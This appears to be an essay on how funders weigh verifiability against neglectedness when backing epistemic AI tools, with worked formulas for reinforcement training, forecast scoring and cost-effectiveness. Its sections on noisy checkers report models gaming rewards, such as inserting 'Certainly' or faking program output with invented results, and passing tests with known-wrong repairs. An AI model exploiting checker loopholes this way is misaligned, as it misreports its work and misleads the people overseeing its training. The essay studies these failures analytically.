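# Verifiability and Neglectedness in Choosing Which Epistemic AI Projects to Fund

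## The choice between measurable progress and neglected work

Epistemic AI means AI systems and tools that help people form true beliefs and make sound decisions. It includes chatbots that answer questions truthfully and more specialised products such as fact-checkers and forecasting systems. People can check some of this work quickly, for example by seeing whether a forecast comes true or a program runs without crashing. Advice to a government about a treaty is harder to check, because years may pass before anyone can say whether it was good, and people may still disagree then.

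Philanthropic funders who want better epistemic AI therefore have to choose between work with measurable results and work that companies neglect. A company may have been about to do the measurable work anyway, for profit. A grant for neglected work can make more difference, but the funder is less likely to find out whether it did.

### What epistemic AI covers

"Epistemics" is the field's shorthand for how people form and test beliefs. In April 2026, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published Owen Cotton-Barratt and Lukas Finnveden's essay *AI for AI for Epistemics*. The essay uses the term to include both getting AI systems to give more truthful answers and building tools that improve their users' thinking. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, separates epistemic tools from coordination tools,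 such as systems that negotiate agreements or monitor compliance with them. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026), takes a broader view and describes large language models themselves as agents that pursue epistemic goals and shape what a society collectively knows.

Five kinds of work come up repeatedly in this field, and they differ a good deal in how easily anyone can check them.

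Forecasting is the most familiar example of work with measurable progress. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a hypothetical tool that a user asks how good British AI will be in two years. The tool turns that vague question into several with definite answers, looks up how often similar things have happened before, searches for recent news and returns probabilities. When the date arrives, anyone can score them. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

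In code-scored research, researchers can find out whether an idea works by running a program. For example, if an AI system proposes a change to the software that trains an image classifier, they can do a test run to see whether the error rate falls.

Evidence synthesis means combining scattered findings into an accurate overall picture. A simple case is finding all the randomised trials of a medical treatment and pooling their results. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Finnveden describes this example as too narrow to help much with strategy. More ambitious synthesis has to weigh conflicting evidence of different types, for instance to explain why a country's birth rate fell.

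A ministry seeking strategic advice might ask what would follow from each of two options. The scenario planner in the *Design sketches* simulates the situation hundreds of times, with AI systems playing the main actors and another system judging the consequences, and then reports which decisions mattered. But nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030.

Conceptual clarification is the hardest of the five to evaluate. People who argue about whether an AI system could be conscious may mean different things by "conscious", and a good AI assistant could separate the meanings and show which disagreements remain. No event will confirm that it drew the right distinctions. In the Forethought essay, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden contrast this work with forecasting, for which accuracy is a fairly straightforward standard. They write that it is hard to say what makes a clarification "actually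 clarifying, rather than just satisfying".

### Who builds it and who pays

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other large AI companies make the general models that almost everything else in the field runs on. They also sell some epistemic products, such as "deep research" tools that read many sources and write a report. Startups build on the companies' models. FutureSearch, for example, applies AI to forecasting and other difficult questions, and in 2024 had funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy to develop tests of forecasting ability. Nonprofits do research and make tools. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute makes SquiggleAI, which writes small programs that estimate uncertain quantities.

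Funding from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is unsettled. Its *Request for Proposals* offered about $8–10 million for AI that improves forecasting and "sound reasoning", with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million. For-profit applicants had to meet a higher standard. Applications closed in February 2026. Later that month, the foundation announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund has been inactive since 30 March, though Coefficient Giving still makes key forecasting grants through other funds.

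Other programmes are smaller. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve-week pilot projects in 2025. A grant round by the Cosmos Institute and FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, offered a total of $1 million in cash and computing credits. The Cosmos Institute's *Project Grants, AI and Truth-Seeking* advertised fast grants of $1,000 to $10,000 for 90-day prototypes, with larger awards possible. 80,000 Hours calls the handful of projects in this area "a drop in the ocean" compared with the billions that companies invest in broadly capable AI.

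### Why not wait for better models

General AI progress will improve many of these tools whether or not a foundation funds them. The case for funding them anyway is that the order in which technologies arrive matters. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that the world probably cannot prevent technologies with large commercial potential from being developed, but that people can affect how fast and in what order technologies develop. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others, and called this differential technological development. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, cite low-emission energy as an existing case where relative timing limits a harm. The approach works only if someone can anticipate a technology's effects and change when it arrives, and they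 conclude that each is sometimes possible.

The hope for epistemic AI is that it will provide good advice before the decisions that need it. In *Project ideas*, Finnveden grants that AI will be able to help with hard policy questions later, which is a strong reason to leave them alone today, but he worries that the help may come only after AI has acquired the capabilities that cause the problems. Forethought adds a second reason to hurry. People with better tools can more easily recognise what improves their reasoning, so an early lead or an early decline could compound.

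Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that a grant may speed up the most obviously profitable applications by a few weeks or months. Where incentives are weaker or other obstacles stand in the way, the gain may be many months or even years, though probably not decades. A short gain could still matter if it put a protective capability ahead of the dangerous one it is meant to counter. Forethought suggested that around 30% of people working on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, should focus on such applications. 80,000 Hours is more cautious and would like to see perhaps a few hundred people working in its somewhat narrower area.

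### Training by reward, and benchmarks

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, and the training software makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose the model tries sixteen times to repair a faulty program and four of its repairs pass a set of automatic tests. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25. In one common version of the method, each success then counts as 0.75 above average and each failure as 0.25 below, and the software strengthens or weakens the behaviour behind each attempt in proportion. Nobody has to write out the correct repair, but every attempt needs a score. Automatic tests can supply these scores for very little money, and training on them is called reinforcement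 learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Without an automatic check, developers have to ask people to rate the attempts or use a second model as an AI judge.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a common scoring rule, which lets developers compare models on equal terms. ForecastBench, for instance, compares the accuracy of AI and human forecasters on the same kinds of questions. Benchmarks affect what developers work on next, although running one does not itself change a model. Forethought gives two reasons why a good metric speeds up progress. The metric can serve as a training signal, as the result of each game did when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned by playing against itself, and it gives developers a target to beat. Coefficient Giving hoped that tests of sound reasoning would have a similar effect, and preferred projects that would publish their results and keep adding new models.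 Benchmarks also appeal to funders because a grantee can report scores from before and after the grant.

### The argument against following the clearest progress

Training and benchmarks both depend on being able to check outputs. From there one can argue that the projects with the most impressive results are often poor uses of charitable money:

1. The easier it is to check an output, the easier it is to train AI to produce it and to show progress.
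2. What is easy to train and to show attracts commercial builders.
3. What others will build soon gains little from a grant.
4. So the projects with the clearest progress tend to be those where a grant changes least.

The first premise generalises from the success of AI at programming. In the Forethought essay, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden say that coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, are so good partly because there is "great access to ground truth about what works". Ground truth here means a fact, independent of anyone's opinion, that an output can be scored against. In his 2024 Forethought essay, Finnveden had similarly distinguished AI for building things, such as software or robots, from AI for understanding the world. Building usually has better empirical feedback, suits precise mathematical models better, splits more easily into separate parts and attracts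 less political bias. He allowed exceptions to all four points. Forecasting looks like one, since he classed it as understanding but its questions eventually get definite answers that developers can train on. Feedback on scenario planning, by contrast, is likely to be "slower and noisier", according to the *Design sketches*.

The second premise mentions only ease of measurement, but commercial value matters too. In its call for proposals, Coefficient Giving expected AI companies to make progress largely by improving on "easy-to-measure tasks of clear economic importance", and it wanted to add something that the companies might not provide by default. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think that investor interest in AI forecasting probably exists already, and that a strong and legible track record will help powerful forecasting tools find users.

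The third premise relies on the idea of counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it. If a company would have released the same tool a month later, the grant only made the tool available a month sooner. 80,000 Hours accepts that commercial incentives generally reduce the counterfactual impact of working on something, and recommends looking for gaps in the market. It expects forecasting tools for financial trading to appear by default, but sees much less commercial pressure to build tools for reasoning about ethics. Finnveden gives a blunter rule in the 2024 essay: "Avoid building stuff that others will build better."

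A funder can accept this conclusion as a tendency and still find measurable projects more appealing. Coefficient Giving took both positions in its call for proposals. It thought that general-purpose models might match superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, before 2030 even without special training in forecasting. But it was also more confident in its plans for forecasting than in those for sound reasoning, and it expected to fund more forecasting projects, though it said this might reverse.

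There is a further premise that the argument leaves unstated. Steps 1 to 4 say where a grant changes little. They do not establish that the same money would achieve more elsewhere, and for that a funder also has to believe:

5. A grant can improve hard-to-verify work at all.

The lack of feedback that discourages companies will also hamper a grantee. In the Forethought essay, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden expect most epistemic tools to become somewhat useful anyway, because the underlying models make sensible judgements. Making a tool very good is harder when its developers can't tell better from worse. Human judgement can fill the gap, but it becomes relatively more expensive as AI takes over more of the development work. A project could also do harm. If people reward the answers they find helpful, training may produce an assistant that is persuasive but wrong, and its users may never notice.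 Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden name work worth starting now, such as collecting human judgements about what wise decisions look like and studying how current tools fail, but they say they have no clear picture of what the solutions will be.

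## What makes an output easy or hard to verify

Verifiability is how quickly and accurately someone can check the quality of an output, and how few resources the check takes. Speed is the time between receiving the output and reaching a verdict. The resources are the money, computing or expert hours each verdict takes. Accuracy needs two numbers, the rate of accepting bad work (false positives) and the rate of rejecting good work (false negatives), because a checker that rarely makes one error may often make the other. A task can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, asking a passer-by whether an essay on monetary policy seems right is quick and takes few resources, but the answer tells you little about the essay's quality.

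Checking an output can be much easier than producing it, about as hard, or much harder. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples of each in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025). A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Anyone can recommend a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether people benefit from it.

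How easy an output is to verify depends partly on the task and partly on work people have already done. Someone who writes an answer key for a maths competition, or a thorough set of tests for a program, does the hard part of the checking once, and every later check takes almost no effort.

### Verifier's law

Wei's "verifier's law" is the claim that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He adds that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Five properties matter for training: people agree on what a good solution is (objective truth), a check takes a few seconds (speed), many checks can run at once (scalability), the verdict closely follows the real quality (low noise), and the check can rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them (continuous reward). One of his examples, finding the smallest hexagon that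 can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length one, has all five. A program can measure any proposed packing immediately, and a smaller outer hexagon is a better answer.

Epistemic work seldom looks like that. The five kinds of it have Wei's properties to very different degrees:

| | Objective truth | Speed | Scalability | Low noise | Continuous reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Yes, if the question is precise | Days to years for new questions, seconds for past ones | High | Poor for one forecast, good over hundreds | Yes |
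| Code-scored research | Yes, for whatever the program measures | Seconds to days | High, within the computing budget | Good if the tests cover what matters | Usually |
| Evidence synthesis | For pooled trials, mostly; for broad causal questions, disputed | Hours to weeks of expert reading | Low | Moderate: citations are checkable, balance much less so | Rough rankings by readers |
| Strategic advice | Only for the option taken | Months to years | Very low | Poor, because luck affects the outcome | Weak |
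| Conceptual clarification | Disputed | Quick reactions, no final answer | Only with many readers or AI judges | Unknown | Only as preference |

Forecasting's only serious weakness is that its outputs are slow to verify, and the large number of available questions partly makes up for this. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions drawn from more than 600,000 that had already resolved on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Researchers can also have AI systems write new questions and resolve them later, as *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes.

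Research scored by code does well in every column, but its checks can still accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checkers that make mistakes. In one study, an attacker making repeated attempts found a repair that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems.

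As evidence for his law, Wei points out that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as he also says, a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few well-known hard-to-check benchmarks to compare with. The word "proportional" in the law also can't be taken literally, since no one has a unit of verifiability. The better argument for the law is that quick, accurate checks allow many training steps, each of which teaches the model something.

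### Numbers, experiments and "just thinking about it"

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. He writes about research on making AI systems behave as intended, but the division applies more widely.

In "number-go-up" work, the main question is whether a precise measurement improved, such as a language model's error in predicting internet text. Normal science involves vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well run, whether an explanation fits the rest of the data, and what it predicts. Scientists still have a good record of reaching agreement, which Carlsmith attributes to repeated contact with experimental results and to formal methods such as mathematical proof. When people have to judge conceptual research, they can rely on neither. They form a view by thinking and arguing, but they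 never get to look up the answer. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where disagreements last much longer.

Whether work counts as conceptual research depends on the available checks, not on the kind of thinking involved. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Work can also change category. For example, some theoretical ideas about how AI systems might deceive their developers became testable once models were capable enough to experiment on.

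Research scored by code is mostly number-go-up work, and a review of medical trials is normal science. Conceptual clarification is in the last category almost by definition. Forecasting moves between categories, because people can only argue about a forecast for 2030 when it is made, but can score it numerically in 2030.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that the three categories are a distraction and that only the spectrum from easy-to-verify to hard-to-verify progress matters. On his account, a few people in any science can see which ideas are right from hints and indirect evidence. They then gather increasingly direct evidence until the others have to accept those ideas. Philosophy has no such evidence to gather, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them can rise and hire others like themselves. Carlsmith agreed that the spectrum is what ultimately matters, but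 he thought it important to know why a task falls where it does. He considered experimental feedback and formal methods among the main reasons.

For a funder, Carlsmith's answer seems right. The spectrum is enough for deciding how much to trust a result, but only the causes suggest how to make the next one easier to trust. For example, someone can write a test suite, make a vague prediction precise, or find an experiment that bears on a theoretical claim.

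Carlsmith thinks it is unclear whether conceptual research will in practice be much harder to automate than experimental science. He already finds AI systems useful for thinking through philosophical questions, and researchers can get feedback on an argument without waiting for lab results.

### Truth that comes late and truth that never comes

Some outputs are hard to verify only because the facts arrive late. If a tool gives a 70% chance that a trade agreement will be signed within six months, anyone can score that forecast once the six months are over. The delay is a serious drawback, but developers can partly avoid it. For example, they can ask a model about events that have already happened, but only after its training data ends, and score the answers immediately.

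A clarification can only be checked by someone's judgement, and waiting doesn't make it easier to verify. Suppose an assistant tells two people arguing about AI consciousness that one of them means the ability to feel and the other means the ability to report on one's own states. They may still be grateful a year later, but the distinction could be neat and wrong, or could leave out what they really disagreed about.

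Strategic advice has each of these problems to some degree. A ministry that follows a recommendation eventually sees what happened, but never what would have happened under the other option. It also can't easily separate good advice from good luck, because it won't face the same decision many times.

Even when there is no final answer, people can check parts of the work. They can look up a citation, redo the arithmetic or notice that two paragraphs contradict each other. These checks are better at exposing faults than at confirming quality. If an assistant points out a gap in an argument, an expert can usually tell whether the gap is real. If the assistant reports that nothing is missing, the expert has to look for gaps to check.

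### How a score becomes training

RLVR, the training on automatic checks described earlier, shows in detail why accurate checks are so valuable. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a widely used version called GRPO, which divides each attempt's distance from the group's average reward by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

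If a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for each correct attempt and 0 for each wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training makes the two correct attempts considerably more likely and the six wrong ones a little less likely. If all eight attempts had failed, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. A problem that is easy to check is therefore useful for training only if the model sometimes solves it.

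Now suppose the checker gives the wrong verdict at random on 20% of attempts, good and bad alike. A correct attempt earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2. The gap between them has shrunk from 1 to 0.6, which is what Rad and colleagues' formula gives:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate = 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6

The noisy checker also shrinks the advantages. With a perfect checker, a correct attempt scored 2.31 higher than a wrong one after normalisation. With the noisy checker, the expected difference is about 1.26 if the group is large. Correct attempts still score higher on average, and over many attempts the mistakes tend to cancel out. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, random errors slow learning without changing where it ends, as long as J is above zero. When J is zero, the verdicts carry no information, and when it is below zero, training makes the model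 worse.

A judge that rewards fluency rather than correctness creates a different problem. Suppose that of the eight attempts, two are correct but clumsy, three are wrong but fluent, and three are wrong and clumsy. If the judge passes only the fluent ones, the mean reward is 0.375. The fluent mistakes then have an advantage of about +1.29 and the correct answers about −0.77, so every round of training makes fluent mistakes more common. Eight thousand attempts from the same mix would give the same numbers, so collecting more data would only reinforce the mistakes.

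Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the difference on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect checker and added errors of their choosing, so they always knew how well the model was really doing. The small Qwen model they trained began with about 21% of its answers correct. After training, its results were:

| Error added to the checker | Correct on a single try |
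|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

With "Certainly", the model mostly kept doing the sums and added the word at the start. It stopped improving because nearly everything it wrote now passed. With "python", it learned to write something that looked like a computer program, followed by a made-up result. Longer training did not reliably repair such damage. Egashira and colleagues also found that a checker's initial error rate is a poor guide, because the model can come to rely on a loophole it rarely used at first.

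These were artificial errors on simple arithmetic, although a larger model showed the same pattern. Random errors can also do harm. Another model in the experiment, OLMo3-7B, reached only 80.0% when the checker randomly rejected half of its right answers, compared with 93.5% when the checker made no errors. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which training collapsed after researchers flipped 30% of the rewards at random, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning.

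The people and AI judges that developers use in place of an automatic checker seldom make purely random errors. In one experiment in the survey, a model graded the individual steps of an argument, and another system was trained on its grades. When researchers reworded that system's answers, 43% of the apparent improvement disappeared, because the grader had been rewarding a particular style.

### How many forecasts it takes

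Forecasting avoids the problem of the biased judge, but a funder has to wait for the outcomes. A forecaster's Brier score is the average squared error over many questions, so 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Brier (1950) introduced the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. His version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2.

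Brier was worried about forecasters who played the scoring system and no longer reported what they believed. His score removes the temptation. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can affect only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. For an event with a 70% chance, an honest forecast scores 0.21 on average. Forecasting 90% raises the average to 0.25, and forecasting 100% raises it to 0.30.

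The second term is luck, and it explains why a few forecasts reveal so little. Even someone who knows the exact probabilities will often look foolish on a single question. To compare two forecasting tools, an evaluator gives both the same questions and looks at the difference between their scores on each. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) has a formula for the number of questions this takes. In its simplest form, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and d is the average difference worth detecting, it is

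n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of reporting a difference, in either direction, when there is none. The 0.84 comes from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real one. An average difference of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.2 therefore requires 7.84 × 0.04 / 0.0004, or about 784, resolved questions.

A difference of 0.02 matters because the gap between superforecasters and the general public was only 0.025 (0.096 versus about 0.121) in earlier ForecastBench results cited in *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026). The assumed standard deviation is also reasonable. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) reports standard deviations of 0.166 and 0.171 for two models' scores on 100 questions. If the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.3, their differences would have a standard deviation of about 0.2.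 With a correlation of 0.5, about 560 questions would be enough. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compare forecasters with market prices under their own assumptions and get roughly 350 for the same difference of 0.02. Detecting a difference of 0.01 would take four times as many questions in each case.

Suppose a grantee's tool answers 50 new questions a month and each takes six months to resolve. Asking 784 questions takes almost 16 months, and the last ones resolve about 22 months after the start. A two-year grant would be nearly over before the funder knew whether the tool was better than its rival. The questions also have to be independent. Ten questions about the same election may all depend on one result, and then they provide much less evidence than ten independent questions would.

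### Trainers, evaluators and buyers

A tool may be easy to verify for one person and hard for another, because they need different things from a check. The trainer has the most demanding needs. In Egashira and colleagues' small experiment, each training run could use 256 attempts per step for 500 steps, or 128,000 attempts to grade. At five minutes each, human graders would need more than 10,000 hours, about five years of full-time work for one person. In practice, a trainer needs an automatic check or an AI judge that imitates human graders.

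Hundreds or thousands of verdicts are enough to evaluate a finished tool, and the evaluator can wait for some of them. Evaluators can use expert panels, as well as forecasts that take months to resolve. A developer may therefore be able to measure a quality reasonably well without being able to train on it directly.

A buyer often has only one case to judge a forecasting tool by. If the tool gives an event an 80% chance and the event doesn't happen, the buyer has learned very little, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see this one time in five. Software is easier to judge because, as Wei points out, anyone can see whether a website works without being able to read its code. A minister reading an AI-written strategy can tell whether it is clear and persuasive, but a clear and persuasive strategy may still be unsound.

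Buyers who can't judge a product usually look at where it came from. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation, as opposed to evaluating the output. A reader who doesn't understand string theory can still learn something about a textbook from its authors' reputations and from peer review. For a forecasting tool, the equivalent is a public record. In Foresight Arena, an AI agent commits to its forecasts in coded form before a deadline and reveals them afterwards, so it can't change them once the result is known. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, who built a system that supplies such records, argue that a forecasting agent cannot be "trusted, licensed, or sold" without a record that others can verify. That claim is too strong, since plenty of consultants sell advice without one. But a forecasting company with a good record can show it to customers, while a company selling conceptual clarity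 has no equivalent.

### When experts can learn good judgement

When there is no automatic check, the obvious substitute is an expert. Whether experts are good enough depends on how they learned. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein found that they largely agreed on this question, even though Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition and Klein had studied firefighters and others who make good decisions under pressure.

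Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition needs an environment with reliable patterns, and enough practice in it with quick, unambiguous feedback. Experienced nurses in a neonatal unit could recognise infants with dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. The infants showed real signs of infection, and the nurses had seen many sick infants and learned what happened to them. Stock pickers and long-term political forecasters don't have these advantages. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, whose long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

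People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. One early twentieth-century doctor was remarkably good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid because he was infecting them himself. He examined their tongues by touch without washing his hands between patients.

An expert's confidence is also not much help in deciding whom to believe. People feel sure when their information is consistent, even if they have little of it, and skill in one task may not carry over to another. An intelligence analyst may get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements about a conflict and almost none on long-term ones, yet feel equally qualified to make both.

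The missing feedback that makes strategic advice hard to verify has also kept experts from learning to judge it well, which is a problem for anyone hoping to train or test epistemic AI on expert ratings. Those ratings may contain a consistent bias that more data cannot remove. However, Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuitive judgements, and a rater with a week to research the advice can do better than a first impression. Carlsmith also observes that philosophers agree fairly well on which work is good, even when they disagree about the answers. Developers could train on such agreement, although raters may also agree because they share a mistake.

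## Neglectedness and counterfactual impact

A funder may know how easy a piece of work is to check and still not know whether someone else is about to do it. Philanthropists who compare causes usually approach that question by asking how neglected a problem is, meaning how few resources others put into it or soon will.

Neglectedness is one of three criteria, along with importance and tractability, that the ITN framework uses to compare problems. Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy. According to *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, which 80,000 Hours later presented as its own method for comparing problems.

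### Good done per extra dollar

Importance is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is higher when fewer resources go to the problem, because each extra dollar is then a larger percentage increase. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability", and defines all three so that most of the units cancel when they multiply:

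good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

Suppose solving a problem would be worth 1,000 units of good, so each 1% solved is worth 10, and a 1% increase in funding would solve 0.05% of the problem. If others spend $10 million a year on it, a $100,000 grant is a 1% increase and does 10 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.5 units of good. If others spent $100 million a year and nothing else changed, the same grant would be a 0.1% increase and would do 0.05 units of good.

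Neglectedness carries so much weight in practice because funding can differ enormously between causes. 80,000 Hours estimates that about $300 billion a year goes to global health and under $100 million to tackling factory farming. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes a similar gap that drew Open Philanthropy to lead poisoning. Donors spent about 45 cents for every year of healthy life lost to lead, roughly a hundredth of the figure for malaria and tuberculosis.

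Arepo (2017) objected in *Against neglectedness* that the formula's middle terms cancel, so it only restates "good done per dollar". That is true, but people can often find out how much others spend on a problem even when they don't know what the next dollar would achieve. Oehlsen treats the three criteria as proxies for cost-effectiveness, to use when estimating it directly is too difficult or too prone to error. A funder who can make a good direct estimate for a particular tool doesn't need the proxies.

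### Why neglect suggests a high return

Neglectedness does no good in itself. It matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so later money buys less. Cotton-Barratt argued that expected benefits often rise roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. If R is the total and k is a constant, then

benefit = k × ln(R) + constant, so the return on the next dollar = k / R

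Going from $1 million to $2 million then does as much good as going from $100 million to $200 million.

Returns may fall much more slowly than this. ABlank (2024), in *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, notes that Open Philanthropy thinks of returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 used a different curve for the charity evaluator GiveWell, with the return on the next dollar proportional to the amount spent raised to the power −0.375. Ten times as much money cuts that return by 90% under the logarithmic rule, but by only about 58% under the GiveWell curve. A tenfold difference in crowding between two fields is therefore much stronger evidence against funding the more crowded one if returns are logarithmic.

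Other funders may also have good reasons for staying away. sbehmer (2018), in *Is Neglectedness a Strong Predictor of Marginal Impact?*, models this by writing the return on the next dollar as

(a + u) / r

where r is what others spend, a is the importance and tractability that a funder can see, and u is whatever the funder can't see. Suppose two causes both look like a 10, and others spend 5 on one and 10 on the other. If u is zero for both, the less crowded cause returns 2 per dollar and the more crowded one returns 1. But if others spend less because they know of an obstacle, and u is −5 for the less crowded cause, its return is (10 − 5) / 5 = 1 and the advantage has gone. In the extreme case, where all funders are well informed and want the same things, they move money around until every funded cause has the same return. The causes with no money at all are then the worst ones.

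sbehmer's remedy is to look for causes that others neglect for reasons unrelated to impact, such as caring less about the people who would benefit. 80,000 Hours likewise accepts neglectedness as a good sign only when the neglect has bad reasons behind it, though it thinks this is common.

Epistemic AI projects are often neglected for mixed reasons. Companies may neglect a tool for ethical reasoning because few customers would pay for it, which is no evidence against its value to society. They may also neglect it because they can't tell a good version from a bad one, and a grantee would have the same trouble. A funder who knows only that nobody is building the tool can't tell these explanations apart. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* adds that it is hard to judge in advance whether a cause is hopeless, since one that looks intractable in year two may become tractable by year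 five. For that reason, the foundation now puts somewhat less weight on tractability and significantly more on importance.

### Money that others will spend later

Someone will probably solve any solvable research problem eventually, as Cotton-Barratt points out, so the main effect of extra work is to bring the solution forward. His *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) turns this into a formula. Suppose the solution would arrive in year n, when everyone together is spending R(n) a year. An extra dollar today means one dollar less to spend at the end. At that year's rate of spending, a dollar takes 1/R(n) years to spend, so the solution arrives that much sooner. If having the solution is worth B a year, the extra dollar is worth

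B / R(n)

The spending in this formula is what others will spend when the work is nearly finished, so a field that has little funding today can still be a poor place to give. If others will be spending $1 million a year by then, a grant of $100,000 brings the solution forward by about five weeks. If companies have entered the field and are spending $50 million a year, the same grant brings it forward by about 18 hours.

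For rough estimates, Cotton-Barratt simplifies this to

value per dollar = p × B / (R(0) × ln(y/z))

where R(0) is current annual spending and p is the chance of a solution by the time total spending has grown from z to y. His example is nuclear fusion, with $5 billion of annual spending, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending is a hundred times as large. The result is about $22 of benefit per dollar. The formula can use today's spending only because it assumes that spending keeps growing at a constant rate. A rush of private investment breaks that assumption, and the formula then overstates what a grant achieves.

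Estimates of neglectedness also depend on whose money a funder counts. Oehlsen writes that Open Philanthropy typically left out private investment. This omission probably makes little difference for lead poisoning, but for AI forecasting it would exclude the trading firms and AI companies that may be the most likely to build it. Coefficient Giving's newer description of neglectedness includes businesses among the "others" whose attention counts.

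Indirect work also complicates estimates of neglectedness. For example, few institutes study ageing directly, but much other biomedical research helps them. 80,000 Hours usually leaves such help out of its neglectedness score and lowers the solvability score instead, because doubling the direct work in a small field adds less when most of the progress comes from outside it. This applies to much of epistemic AI, where a large part of the progress comes from improvements in general-purpose models.

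### Neglected corners and increasing returns

A crowded field may contain work that almost nobody does. Linsefors (2023), in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, gives the example of nuclear war, which gets a fair amount of attention overall, although ways of producing food during a nuclear winter get very little. Coefficient Giving similarly says that donors who develop expertise in a crowded area can find specific places where more money would still have a large effect. In AI forecasting, one such place might be questions that matter to public health agencies but have no trading value.

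Almost anything looks neglected if described narrowly enough. 80,000 Hours warns that someone with a motive could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it, and insists on using the same definition to assess importance and neglectedness. A funder who counts only the money going to forecasts for public health agencies must also count only the benefits to those agencies.

A more basic objection is that returns sometimes increase. A half-developed vaccine, for example, protects nobody. Arepo uses the term "clustered value problems" for cases where nearly all the benefit comes when the last piece is in place, and every dollar spent along the way is equally necessary. Early work can also be unproductive because, as Šimčikas (2020) points out in *A cause can be too neglected*, pioneers have no earlier knowledge to build on and no experienced colleagues, and often have to persuade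 people to care about a problem they have never heard of.

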